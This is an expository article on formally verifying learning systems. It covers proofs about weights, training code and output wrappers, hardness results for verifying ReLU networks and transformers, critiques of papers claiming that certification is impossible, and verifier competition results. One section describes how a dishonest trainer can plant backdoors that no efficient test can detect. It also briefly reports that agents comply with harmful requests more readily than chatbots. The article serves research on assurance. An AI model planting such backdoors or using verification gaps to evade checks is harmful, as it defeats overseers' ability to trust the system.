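# Proving properties of learned weight updates and proving properties of the code around them

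## What a proof about weights, training code or a wrapper says

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a program meets a precisely stated requirement on every input it could receive. Engineers have applied it to operating-system kernels, compilers and cryptographic libraries, whose code stays the same until somebody edits it. Training a neural network, however, keeps changing the numbers that determine its outputs, and a proof about one set of numbers may fail for the next. A claim to have "verified" an AI system can refer to those numbers, to the program that changes them, or to the software between the network and the world. Whether the proof still holds after more training depends on which of these it covers.

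### The parts of a learning system

A neural network computes a function f(x; θ), where x is the input and θ (theta) stands for the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Large language models have billions of weights. Changing the weights changes the function, even if the arithmetic stays the same.

Training code is the program that sets the weights. It scores the network on some examples with a loss L, a number that grows as the outputs move away from the desired ones. It then computes the gradient ∇L, which lists how steeply L rises with each weight, and moves every weight a little way downhill:

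θ' = θ − η∇L(θ)

The learning rate η (eta) sets the length of the step, and the change from θ to θ' is a weight update. Real training code uses refinements of this rule. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026), a framework for writing and verifying neural networks in the proof assistant Lean, gives the general step as θₜ₊₁ = Opt(θₜ, ∇L(θₜ; Bₜ), sₜ), where Bₜ is the batch of examples for step t and sₜ is the information kept from earlier steps. The simple rule is enough for this section.

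A network on its own only maps inputs to outputs. The scaffold is the software that turns it into an agent: the prompts, the tools, the memory and the loop that calls the model repeatedly. The scaffold itself matters for safety. Agents are often more willing to comply with harmful requests than the same language model run as a chatbot, according to Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a survey of research priorities in AI safety. The wrapper is the part of the surrounding code that checks, alters or blocks the network's outputs. Examples include a filter that stops an agent's command to delete files and a limiter that caps the voltage a learned controller can request. Gradient steps change the network's weights but not the wrapper's code.

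### The parts of a formal proof

A specification is a formula that a program or network should satisfy, and the implementation is the program or network itself. A proof shows through logical steps that the implementation satisfies the specification. In a machine-checked proof, a program such as Lean, Rocq or Dafny has checked every step.

The compression library lean-zip, for example, has a proof that compressing any array of bytes shorter than one gigabyte and then decompressing the result gives back the original. The specification is a few lines long and covers far more inputs than anyone could test.

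Every such proof depends on a trusted base, which is everything that must be right for the proof to apply to the running system but has not itself been proved. The developers of seL4, a small operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof of its C code, publish theirs in *What the Proofs Assume*. It lists about 340 lines of ARM assembly, about 1,200 lines of boot code, hardware that behaves as the formal model predicts, and attached devices that do not overwrite the kernel's memory. It also includes the assumptions that the logic is consistent and that the proof checker worked correctly. The proof that secrets do not leak covers only the channels in the model, which leaves out timing.

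That last assumption can fail. In July 2026 Lean's maintainers fixed a fault in its kernel, the small core that accepts or rejects proofs. A malicious program could make the kernel accept a proof of False, from which any theorem follows, as the release note in The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) explains. In September the security firm Trail of Bits reported a different kind of fault. Its *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) exploits a string function whose compiled code disagreed with its logical definition. The exploit needs a proof method that runs compiled code and accepts the result, so the compiler must be trusted too. Lean includes the extra axiom this requires when a user lists the axioms behind a proof. Both exploits take deliberate effort. For an honest proof, the seL4 developers seem right to advise worrying about the assumptions on assembly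 and hardware before the checker. Unreviewed proofs written by AI deserve more suspicion, and The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* puts them in its "malicious" category for that purpose.

### Three statements and their quantifiers

With these parts in hand, the claims that people make about verified learning systems mostly reduce to one of these:

- The gradient statement: the code computes ∇L correctly.
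- The network statement: for all inputs x, the network with weights θ' satisfies P.
- The wrapper statement: for all weights θ and all inputs x, the wrapper's output satisfies S.

George and colleagues have a machine-checked proof that gradients are computed correctly for a class of networks. The proof does not cover the GPU kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on a graphics processor. *LARK* (2026) provides Lean-checked proofs that kernels written by language models compute what the corresponding Torch operations define. Neither work proves anything about which outputs the trained network will give. The gradient is the slope of the loss, so if bad outputs have a low loss, training with correct gradients can still move the network toward them.

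The network statement covers the outputs for every input x, but only for one list of weights, θ', which is a constant like the 7 in "7 is prime". After another update the weights are θ'', and "the network with weights θ'' satisfies P" is a new, unproved statement. It may be true, but the old proof gives no reason to think so. A system that keeps modifying itself would face this problem at every change. For example, the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving the rewrite worthwhile, would need a new proof each time.

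The wrapper statement also quantifies over all weights θ, so its proof still holds when an update replaces one value of θ with another. No training run, corrupted data or attacker who replaces the weights can break this guarantee, provided the wrapper still runs and its code has not changed. *PerMIT* (2026), a design for protecting the long-term memory of language-model agents, includes a Lean-checked theorem of this form that holds "for arbitrary agent strategies", including those of a retrained model.

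The proof cannot use any fact about θ, so S can only express properties that the wrapper can enforce without relying on the network.

### One weight, worked through

A minimal example is the network f(x) = wx, which has a single weight w and takes inputs x from 0 to 1. The property P is f(x) ≤ 1, and training has so far reached w = 0.9.

P holds because x is at most 1, which makes 0.9x at most 0.9. A neural-network verifier is a tool that tries to prove that one network has a property for every input in a set. It often uses bound propagation, which extends the same reasoning to larger networks. This method starts from the range of the inputs, here 0 to 1, and computes guaranteed lower and upper limits for each layer in turn. The toy network has one layer, and its output limits are 0 and 0.9.

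Now let the network learn from one example, x = 1 with desired output y = 2. The squared loss is L(w) = (wx − y)², and its derivative is 2x(wx − y). At w = 0.9 that comes to 2 × 1 × (0.9 − 2) = −2.2. With η = 0.1 the update is

w' = 0.9 − 0.1 × (−2.2) = 1.12

and f(1) is now 1.12. Property P is false. It fails for every input above about 0.893. The training code made no mistake: the derivative was exact, and the loss fell from 1.21 to about 0.77, as it should. A machine-checked proof of the gradient code would be as valid after the step as before it.

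Training can make P false even when the data looks harmless. The previous example had a desired output of 2, which P forbids. Suppose instead that the only example is x = 0.5 with desired output 0.6, well under the limit. The weight that fits it perfectly is 1.2. The first step moves w from 0.9 to 0.915, and the eighth takes it past 1. From then on P is false at x = 1, an input that never appeared in training.

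For this network P holds exactly when w ≤ 1, so one could prove P in advance for a range of weights. If w is between 0.8 and 1, the output is between 0 and 1. Such a range is a locally invariant domain, a region of weight space around θ in which every weight vector is certified to meet the specification. The update to 0.915 stays inside it and needs no new proof, while the update to 1.12 leaves it. *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (2021) applies this idea to larger networks by verifying an interval around each weight and starting again once the weights leave it. Wider intervals tolerate bigger updates but give looser output limits, and at some width the proof fails. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) reuses the verifier's earlier division of the problem into cases, and proves that this works for sufficiently small changes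 to the last layer. Both methods can reuse earlier work only while the weights stay close to their old values.

The wrapper returns min(f(x), 1), the smaller of the network's output and 1. The smaller of two numbers is never more than either of them, so the result is at most 1, and the proof doesn't use w. The table gives the outputs at x = 1, where the desired answer is 2.

| w | f(1) | Is f(x) ≤ 1 for all x from 0 to 1? | min(f(1), 1) |
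|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | yes | 0.9 |
| 1.12 | 1.12 | no | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | no | 1 |
| −5 | −5 | yes | −5 |

Every entry in the last column obeys the limit but is wrong. At w = 2, the network gets the training example exactly right, but the wrapper lowers the output to 1. The wrapper returns 1 for every input from 0.5 upwards, so half of the input range gets the same output. At w = −5, the network is far off, and the wrapper leaves its output unchanged because −5 is less than 1.

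Clipping generalises to networks with many outputs. In *CAffNet* (2026), the final layer leaves the network's output alone if it meets a set of linear constraints, and otherwise replaces it with the nearest candidate that does. A theorem guarantees, under a stated assumption, that the result meets the constraints for any input. *Pinet* (2025) uses a similar projection, with constraints for the behaviour designers require and a training objective for the behaviour they prefer. The proof covers only the required behaviour, so the quality of the output still depends on the weights. For an agent, the equivalent of −5 is a badly wrong file edit that a wrapper lets through because its only rule is to block deletions.

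### The two gaps

A program can go wrong because it doesn't meet its specification or because the specification requires the wrong behavior. A proof that the program meets its specification rules out the first problem, but it doesn't show that the specification fits the world the program runs in.

A proof closes a gap only if the trusted base holds, and the one-line wrapper shows how that can fail. Its proof was about real numbers, but computers use floating-point numbers, which include infinities and NaN ("not a number"), a special value for undefined results. If training diverges and w overflows to infinity, then at x = 0 the network computes infinity times zero, which is NaN. Python's built-in min, given NaN and 1, returns whichever comes first, so min(f(x), 1) returns NaN. Since NaN ≤ 1 is false, the bound that was proved for every w fails. Writing the wrapper as "return f(x) if f(x)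 ≤ 1, otherwise return 1" fixes this, because NaN fails the test and the wrapper returns 1. George and colleagues list library conventions for min and max among the details that verification claims can depend on. They also warn that a verifier often receives an exported copy of a network. If the export changed how the network pads its inputs, the certificate is valid for a different computation from the one the original network performs.

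The same limit applied to the compression library, lean-zip. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an AI agent that ran more than 105 million automated tests on it, looking for bugs. The agent found no memory faults in the verified code, but it did find a way to crash the archive reader, which had no specification, and a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, which every compiled Lean program relies on. The corresponding weak point in a proof about an agent's scaffold is whether the formal model matches the deployed software, which *PerMIT* explicitly says Lean does not check.

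Careful treatment of floating-point numbers and runtimes does not close the gap between the specification and the world. Suppose f(x) sets how far a valve opens, and an engineer chose the limit of 1 to keep a tank from overflowing. If the drain is blocked, the tank can overflow even though the valve stays within its limit and the theorem is true. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, distinguishes the properties people want, the specification, the implementation and physical reality, and sees a substantial difficulty in getting from each level to the next. One proposed remedy is to write a formal model of the world and prove the system safe within it. He objects that this only moves the problem, because somebody then has to show that the model matches the world. The objection is serious, though a written model at least gives critics something definite to criticise.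 seL4's developers concede a milder version of the point about their own kernel, which is that its users may expect behaviour that none of the proved properties captures.

Engineers address this gap through validation, which means checking that a specification meets the needs of users and society. Validation is much easier for a valve than for a general-purpose assistant. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* stresses that formal deduction needs fully specified rules and symbols. Nobody has such rules for "helpful" or "harmless". Singapore AISI's survey accordingly lists AI-written code, scaffolding and containment measures as targets for formal proof, and judges that current methods cannot give strong assurance about how frontier systems behave.

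## Theorems on how hard learned weights are to verify

A proof of the network statement covers one list of weights, so every update needs a new proof. Complexity theory, which classifies problems by how the time and memory needed to solve them grow with the size of the problem, has results on how hard such proofs are to find. Most of these results are discouraging, but they are narrower than some recent papers on AI safety suggest.

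### Checking a ReLU network

The classic results concern ReLU networks, in which each node adds a constant to a weighted sum of its inputs and applies ReLU(z) = max(0, z) to the result. The verification question is whether some input in a given region produces an output that violates P, where linear inequalities describe both the region and the violation. Any such input is a counterexample, and if none exists, P holds throughout the region.

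This problem is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems whose yes-answers come with evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size. An NP-complete problem is in NP and is at least as hard as every other problem in NP. Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for any NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists expect none exists.

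Katz and colleagues published the claim in their 2017 paper introducing the Reluplex verifier. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022), Sälzer and Lange found and repaired mistakes in both halves of the proof.

One half shows hardness by translating 3SAT, a standard NP-complete puzzle, into a network. A 3SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the puzzle is to make all of them true at once. The network gets one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. "Not x" becomes 1 − x, and a clause becomes

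or(x₁, x₂, x₃) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃)

If all three values are 0, the ReLU returns 1 and the clause outputs 0. If at least one is 1, the ReLU returns 0 and the clause outputs 1. A final node adds the clause outputs, so with m clauses the network can output m exactly when some assignment satisfies the formula. A verifier that could quickly decide whether the network can output m would therefore also solve 3SAT quickly.

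But the inputs are real numbers, so setting them all to 0.5 makes every clause output 1, even when no assignment satisfies the formula. Katz and colleagues attached a gadget to each input to exclude such values, but Sälzer and Lange showed that it allows every number from 0 to 1. Their replacement, ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½, equals 0 only at x = 0 and x = 1.

The other half of the proof shows that the problem is in NP. Katz and colleagues proposed guessing a counterexample and running the network on it, but they didn't show that there is always a counterexample with few enough digits to check in polynomial time. Sälzer and Lange instead guess whether each ReLU is on (passing its value along) or off (returning 0). With those choices fixed, the network is linear, and a linear program can check in polynomial time whether a counterexample exists. The difficulty therefore comes from the number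 of on/off combinations, which can be as high as 2ᵏ for k ReLUs. If the number of ReLUs is capped, the problem can be solved in polynomial time. It stays NP-hard if the network is instead limited to one hidden layer and one output, or to three distinct weight values.

A counterexample can also be much easier to check than a proof that none exists. A counterexample is a single input, and one run of the network confirms it. But unless NP equals its complementary class coNP, which few experts believe, some true statements that no counterexample exists have only proofs whose length grows faster than any polynomial in the network's size. A developer who required a proof with every update could face proofs that are too long to check, as well as too hard to find.

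### Transformers

Language models use a different design, the transformer, in which an operation called attention lets each position in a text draw on other positions. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) studies an idealised version, the unique-hard attention transformer, which accepts or rejects texts. The paper considers the problem of deciding whether a given transformer of this kind accepts any text. Deciding this is a basic safety check if acceptance stands for a forbidden behaviour.

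The question is EXPSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with memory that grows exponentially with the input size. This rules out a polynomial-time method without any unproved assumption, whereas NP-completeness rules one out only if P ≠ NP. Deciding whether two such transformers accept the same texts is also EXPSPACE-complete, so no polynomial-time test can determine in general whether a weight update changed which texts a transformer accepts.

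The proof uses the fact that a small transformer can check that a text lists the binary numbers 0000, 0001, 0010 and so on, by using attention to compare each number's digits with those of the previous number. If the text repeats the list, it forms a table in which each pass is a row and each number marks a column. The transformer can then compare each entry with the one above it by finding the last place where the same number appeared. A table with rules of that kind can record everything a computer with an exponentially long memory tape does. Bergsträßer and colleagues use this to build transformers whose size is polynomial in n and whose shortest accepted text has at least 2^(2ⁿ) symbols, which is more than 10³⁰⁸ for n = 10.

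No deployed model could read such a text, because its context window limits the length of its input. This is probably the biggest gap between the theorem and practice. Any text that triggers the forbidden behaviour has to fit in the window, and running the model on it once confirms the violation. If the window's length counts towards the problem's size, the question is therefore back in NP.

The attention also differs, because unique-hard attention copies from the one position with the highest score, while deployed models average over many. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) describes the inability to sum over positions as very limiting. *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (2023) defends the idealisation by citing observations that real transformers often attend to very few positions. Real transformers also fail in practice to learn parity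 (whether a text contains an odd number of 1s), which unique-hard attention cannot compute either. Bergsträßer and colleagues call the evidence mixed on whether training ever produces transformers that count on this scale.

### Rice's theorem and finite networks

Some authors claim that verifying AI systems is impossible even in principle, usually citing Rice's theorem. Rice proved in 1953 that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial semantic property. A property is semantic if it depends only on what a program computes, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't.

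The reason is that no algorithm can solve the halting problem, which is to tell for every program whether it will ever finish. Given any program M, we can write a new one that runs M to the end and then does something forbidden. The new program is safe exactly when M never finishes, so a perfect safety checker would solve the halting problem.

That argument needs programs that can run forever. A network with fixed weights does a bounded amount of work on each input, and with a fixed window it has finitely many inputs, so a checker could in principle try them all. The problem is therefore decidable, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a window of 1,000 give about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ prompts, and checking them all would take an infeasible amount of computation.

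Agents are a harder case. When a scaffold calls a model in a loop and gives it files to write to, the system is much closer to a general program, so Rice's theorem is a reasonable idealisation, just as it is for a web server.

### Papers that claim certification is impossible

*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) argues that no verifier for arbitrary networks can be sound (never certifying a misaligned system), complete (never rejecting an aligned one) and fast. The paper concedes that deployed language models are not strictly Turing-complete (able to run any program), which leaves NP-hardness as the relevant barrier. It also argues that a fast verifier can try only finitely many inputs, and that some misaligned system will behave like an aligned one on all of them.

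The argument about evidence has a gap, because Agarwal's definition gives the verifier the system itself, including its weights, but the proof counts only the inputs the verifier tries. In the paper's example, a classifier outputs 1 when x is above θ and counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Testing a few inputs may not distinguish θ = 0.04 from θ = 0.06, but reading θ does. Similarly, for the network f(x) = wx, checking that w ≤ 1 proved P for infinitely many inputs. The argument is still sound for black-box testing.

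Agarwal also trained a network with two inputs and 32 ReLUs to keep its output at or above 0.5 on a square region. Interval bound propagation certified it on smaller squares covering up to 49% of the region, but not on larger ones. Agarwal takes this as confirmation of the theorem, but it looks more like a weakness of interval bounds, because the network can be checked exactly by solving at most 529 tiny linear programs. The 32 ReLUs are in one layer, so they divide the plane into at most 529 pieces, and the network is linear on each piece.

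The main theorem of *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) is that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether a given rule of self-modification preserves the program's safety status. The theorem assumes arbitrary Turing-complete programs and a rule that makes at least one safe program unsafe. It also assumes that if two programs compute the same function, so do their successors.

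Gradient training breaks that last assumption. If the toy network has two weights, f(x) = abx, the pairs (1, 0.9) and (3, 0.3) both compute 0.9x. After one training step on the earlier example, x = 0.5 with desired output 0.6, at a learning rate of 0.1, the first pair computes about 0.927x, which is still within the limit of 1, but the second computes about 1.037x, which exceeds it. The theorem as it stands therefore doesn't cover weight updates. For a finite network and a known update, one can instead compute the new weights and verify those. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that any single finite system is decidable, and recovers undecidability only by requiring a guarantee that covers finite configurations of every size.

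The paper concludes that a system can have a lasting certificate only if it has stopped changing what it computes. The clipped network min(f(x), 1) is a counterexample, because training changes its outputs but cannot push them above 1. Gumbau Mezquita counts such shields as a sacrifice of generality, which is fair. Without the sweeping assumptions, the result is that nobody can write one checker that correctly judges every rewrite of every program in advance.

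*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) proves a counterpart to the ReLU result, that verifying perfect safety is coNP-complete for systems flexible enough to realise any true-or-false function on a set of inputs. Yao also claims that safe ReLU networks have measure zero among all possible weights, so a random draw would have zero probability of hitting one. That can't be right for a limit such as f(x) ≤ 1 on a bounded region. Outputs vary continuously with the weights, so a network whose outputs stay strictly below the limit still obeys it after any small enough change to its weights, and such networks therefore have positive measure. In Yao's supporting experiment, a small but nonzero share of 50,000 random linear policies (0.372%, or about 186) fell below the hazard threshold.

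Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, cites most of these results as reasons not to expect a general certificate, but acknowledges that they are worst-case results and do not rule out certificates for restricted systems. This reading seems right.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Cryptography gives some reason to doubt that the networks people actually train are easy cases for verification. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) considers a dishonest trainer who delivers a classifier with a backdoor, a secret way to change its answer to any input by altering the input slightly.

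If secure digital signatures exist, a malicious trainer can put a backdoor in any model so that people who can only query it cannot feasibly find even one input where it differs from the original. For some simple networks with a random hidden layer, the trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can detect, even given all the weights and the training data. This second result assumes that continuous learning with errors is hard or, for random ReLU networks, that sparse principal component analysis is hard.

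The stronger theorem implies that if an efficient verifier never certifies a backdoored network as backdoor-free, it must also refuse to certify practically every honest network of that type. If it certified even a modest share of the honest ones, it would be a test that tells the two apart, which the theorem rules out. Evidence about how the trainer produced the weights could still help, since the theorem concerns only tests on the finished network and its data. Later training may not help. Yao claims that no alignment method that preserves a system's capability can reliably remove a cryptographic backdoor.

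### Why some programs yield to proof

Hardness theorems apply to ordinary software too. Verifying arbitrary programs is undecidable, which is worse than NP-complete, yet seL4 and lean-zip have proofs. Such proofs are possible because the theorems cover every program anyone could write, including perverse ones, while programmers mostly write code that they have a reason to expect will work. That reason can often be turned into a proof.

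Such reasons tend to be inductive. For example, suppose a loop goes through a list and replaces every number above 1 with 1. We can prove that every number processed so far is at most 1. This is true before the loop starts, because no numbers have been processed. It stays true after each pass, because the pass ensures that one more number is at most 1 and leaves the earlier ones unchanged. When the loop ends, it is therefore true of the whole list. The length of the proof doesn't depend on the length of the list.

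Training doesn't supply a reason why the network satisfies P. Gradient descent lowers the loss, and an ordinary loss has no term for whether anyone can explain the result. A loop can repeat one instruction a billion times, whereas a network may have a billion different weights. Without a reason why P holds, a verifier resorts to checking cases, and each ReLU can double their number.

Training could reduce the number of cases a verifier must check. A ReLU that stays on or stays off across the whole input region needs no case split, so a developer could add a loss penalty for ReLUs that switch. If 20 switching ReLUs remain, an exact check takes at most about a million linear programs, regardless of the size of the rest of the network. For transformers, Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest looking for classes that cannot encode large counters. They already describe one class that is easier to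 verify, in which attention looks only backwards and breaks ties towards the start of the text, but verifying it is still exponential in the worst case.

Repeating one layer throughout a network allows a proof closer to induction than reducing the number of cases does. If the layer turns numbers between 0 and 1 into numbers between 0 and 1, so does a stack of any number of copies, and after a weight update only that one layer needs checking. Transformers already reuse the same weights at every position in a text, so a lemma about one position might cover texts of any length. The hard part is finding a statement that each step preserves and that implies something useful. The range condition in this example is easy to write down, but it is unclear what statement about a network's inner values would correspond to "does not help with a cyberattack".

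A penalty also applies only during the training run that includes it, so later fine-tuning without it can bring back the switching ReLUs. Architectural structure, such as the constraint layers in *CAffNet* and *Pinet*, stays in place whatever the weights are.

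## Verification experiments on networks whose weights are fixed

Verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete, but that is a worst-case result, and a given network may be easier to verify. Since 2020, an annual competition has measured how often verifiers succeed. The best tools now prove or disprove most of the competition's properties within minutes, on networks with a few hundred to 138 million weights. Most of these properties concern small changes to a single input, a much narrower question than how a system will behave.

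### Bounds and cases

The leading tools combine bound propagation with branch-and-bound, a search that splits a problem into cases when the bounds are too loose to settle it. We can work through both by hand on the small network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x from −1 to 1. Suppose we want to prove that y is never more than 1, which is true because the network computes the absolute value of x.

Since x is between −1 and 1, interval bounds put ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) each between 0 and 1. Adding the two upper limits gives y ≤ 2, which is true but too weak. The two ReLUs can't both return 1, because x would have to be 1 and −1 at once. The interval bounds miss this because they don't track that both ReLUs depend on the same x.

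Branch-and-bound now splits the range at 0. For x from 0 to 1, ReLU(x) is at most 1 and ReLU(−x) is 0, so y ≤ 1. The same argument with the two terms swapped gives y ≤ 1 on the other half, which proves the property. If the bounds had been too loose on one half, the tool would have split that half again. If it had found an input with y above 1, it would have stopped and returned that input as a counterexample.

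The number of cases can grow exponentially. Suppose we add the outputs of k copies of this network, with separate inputs x₁ to xₖ, and try to prove that the total is at most k. Splitting on the sign of x₁ lowers the first copy's upper limit from 2 to 1 but leaves the others at 2. As long as any sign is undecided, the upper limit on the total is at least k + 1. A proof that uses only intervals and sign splits therefore needs all 2ᵏ combinations of signs.

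Better bounds can avoid this. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) never rises above the line (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) never rises above (1 − x)/2. Adding the two lines cancels x and gives y ≤ 1 without a split. The k copies need no splits either. Zonotopes, shapes that record how several quantities depend on shared inputs, also capture that both terms depend on x. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) gives the condition for such a method to be sound: the shape after each operation must contain every value the operation can produce. Zonotopes handle weighted sums exactly, so the looseness comes from ReLUs whose input could have either sign.

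Replacing a ReLU with a straight line does not always give a tight enough bound. On the same range, ReLU(x) − 2ReLU(x − 0.5) has a true maximum of 0.5. To bound it from above, we can replace the second ReLU with a line below it, α(x − 0.5), for any slope α from 0 to 1. A slope of 0 gives an upper bound of 1, and the best slope, 0.25, gives 0.75. Splitting the range at x = 0.5 then gives the exact maximum. α,β-CROWN, the tool that won the competition in both 2025 and 2026, applies this method on a large scale, tuning the slopes by gradient ascent and splitting where the tuned bounds are still too loose.

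According to the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), approximations of this kind can be very loose but work well in practice.

### The verification competition

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest between seven tools on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 tools and a regular track of 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances. An instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and the organisers run every tool on cloud machines of equal cost.

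α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 instances, or 94%. It proved the property in 1,982 of them and found a counterexample in 1,182. Vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University built in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, came second with 3,108. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that searches for counterexamples and computes linear bounds but never splits, solved 1,551. The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on six of the benchmarks.

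| Benchmark | Weights | Time limit | Instances | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 116 s | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| safeNLP (sentence classification) | 4,000 | 20 s | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 (images) | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| ViT (images, transformer) | 68,000–76,000 | 100 s | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
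| VGGNet16 (images) | 138 million | 20 min on average | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Traffic signs (weights of ±1) | 0.9–1.8 million | 480 s | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The tool solved every instance on VGGNet16, the largest network, but left more than a third undecided on vision transformers with less than a thousandth as many weights. One likely reason is that some of the VGGNet16 properties let only a single pixel change. Attention also involves more kinds of nonlinear operations than a ReLU network. The benchmark's designers had already made these transformers easier to verify by cutting them to two or three layers.

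The 94% depends on the choice of benchmarks, so it does not estimate how many questions about neural networks a verifier can answer. Nearly a third of the instances come from safeNLP, whose networks are tiny. The competing teams vote on which benchmarks to include, and the α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24. However, several image benchmarks exclude instances that simple bounds could already prove, which lowers the percentage.

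A 2026 benchmark gives a better idea of how much computing time verification takes. It tests α,β-CROWN on six image classifiers trained with methods meant to make them certifiably robust, using 10,000 test images for each classifier and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. α,β-CROWN timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 tasks. The network with the most timeouts had them on 14% of its tasks. It classified 85% of the test images correctly, but the tool could prove the answer robust for only 60%.

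The tools also disagreed with each other. If one reported a proof and another a counterexample, the organisers ran the network on the counterexample to check which was right. A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or claimed a counterexample without providing a valid one. Agate did so 955 times, and its developer reports that a late bug made its counterexamples invalid. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, did so 94 times and α,β-CROWN once. Vibecheck had no such errors.

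This check catches a false proof only if somebody finds a counterexample. On the vision transformer benchmark, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances, while no other tool reported more than 123. ACT's proofs may be correct, but the benchmark's designers had filtered out the images for which they could find counterexamples, so a false proof would be very hard to expose. Ladner and colleagues warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound tools. ACT received full points on this benchmark, despite ten wrong answers elsewhere.

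Two other benchmarks test directly for unsound tools. SoundnessBench contains hidden counterexamples that standard searches tend to miss, and NeuralSAT got eight of the 60 instances wrong. SAT ReLU turns 3SAT formulas with known answers into networks, much as the NP-hardness proof does. Four tools solved all 100 instances, which had up to 100 variables each, so a benchmark built from an NP-complete problem can still contain many easy cases.

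The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check. For now, "proved" means that a large, complicated program reported success, which is weaker evidence than a machine-checked proof.

### What the proved properties cover

Most of the image benchmarks test local robustness. The verifier takes one image, allows every pixel to change by at most a small amount ε, and tries to prove that the network still gives the correct label. For the vision transformers, ε is 1/255, which is one brightness step in an ordinary digital image. A proof covers only the images within that range. These transformers mislabel about four in ten of the unaltered test images.

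The ACAS Xu properties are broader and cover ranges of aircraft states. In the cersyve benchmark, the verifier must determine whether a safety condition holds over a controller's whole bounded state space, and α,β-CROWN solved all 12 instances. Checking the whole state space comes much closer to the assurance an engineer would want. It is feasible here partly because the controllers have only two to six state variables and a formula defines which states are safe.

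safeNLP comes closest to the behaviour of a chatbot. One of its datasets contains questions from users who want to know whether they are talking to a machine. A language model converts each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small network with 128 ReLUs classifies the list. The designers reworded each sentence in several ways and drew the smallest box that contained all the resulting lists. A proof shows that the small network gives the right class everywhere in that box. Another rewording could fall outside the box, and the proof covers neither the language model that produced the numbers nor the chatbot's reply. A counterexample has a similar weakness, because it is a list of numbers that may not correspond to any sentence.

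Proving that the assistant never denies being a machine would require a formula for what counts as a denial, and the proof would have to hold for every conversation.

### Proofs that use an understanding of the network

Verifying local robustness doesn't require understanding how the network works. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to shorten proofs by first working out what algorithm the network had learned. They trained 151 transformers, each with one layer, one attention head and a different random start, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Their theorems give a lower bound on each transformer's accuracy over all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) inputs.

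Running the network on every input gives the exact accuracy, 99.92% on average, but takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations. To reduce the computation, Gross and colleagues examined the network's weights. They found that the network attends to each number about 3.4 times as much as to the number just below it, then copies whatever it attends to. The order of the inputs hardly matters.

These facts allow a much shorter proof. It checks only sequences with at most three different numbers (the largest, the last and one other) and assumes the worst case for the effect of order. It takes about 2²⁵ operations, roughly four million times fewer than the brute-force proof, and guarantees an average accuracy of at least 95.3%. Going from four input numbers to five multiplies the number of operations by about 80 for the brute-force proof, but only by about 1.6 for the shorter one.

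Shorter proofs than this gave much weaker bounds. One that needs about 2²¹ operations guarantees an accuracy of only 70.2%. The bounds are weaker because the explanation of the network is not exact, and whatever it leaves out looks like noise. A proof that doesn't account for how the noise in different parts of the network combines must assume the worst case. Gross and colleagues call this a key challenge. It already weakens the bounds a lot in a network with one layer, and I expect it to be worse in deeper networks.

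These bounds also differ from the robustness proofs because they cover every possible input, but only on average. A guarantee of 95.3% therefore allows about one wrong answer in 21, without identifying which inputs the network gets wrong. That may be good enough for accuracy, but it would not prove that a network never behaves in a particular way.

Later work has used the idea mainly to judge explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) uses compact proofs to test an explanation's accuracy and simplicity, since a better account of a network should give a tighter bound from a shorter proof. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tries to extend findings about attention from a single input to a small neighbourhood around it, and applies this to GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights. In the model's second layer, its method certified 47.9% of 480 attention queries at a perturbation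 size of 0.001, compared with 0.2% for CROWN, a standard linear-bound method. These certificates cover a step inside the model, many steps before its text output.

### Bounds on what a language model outputs

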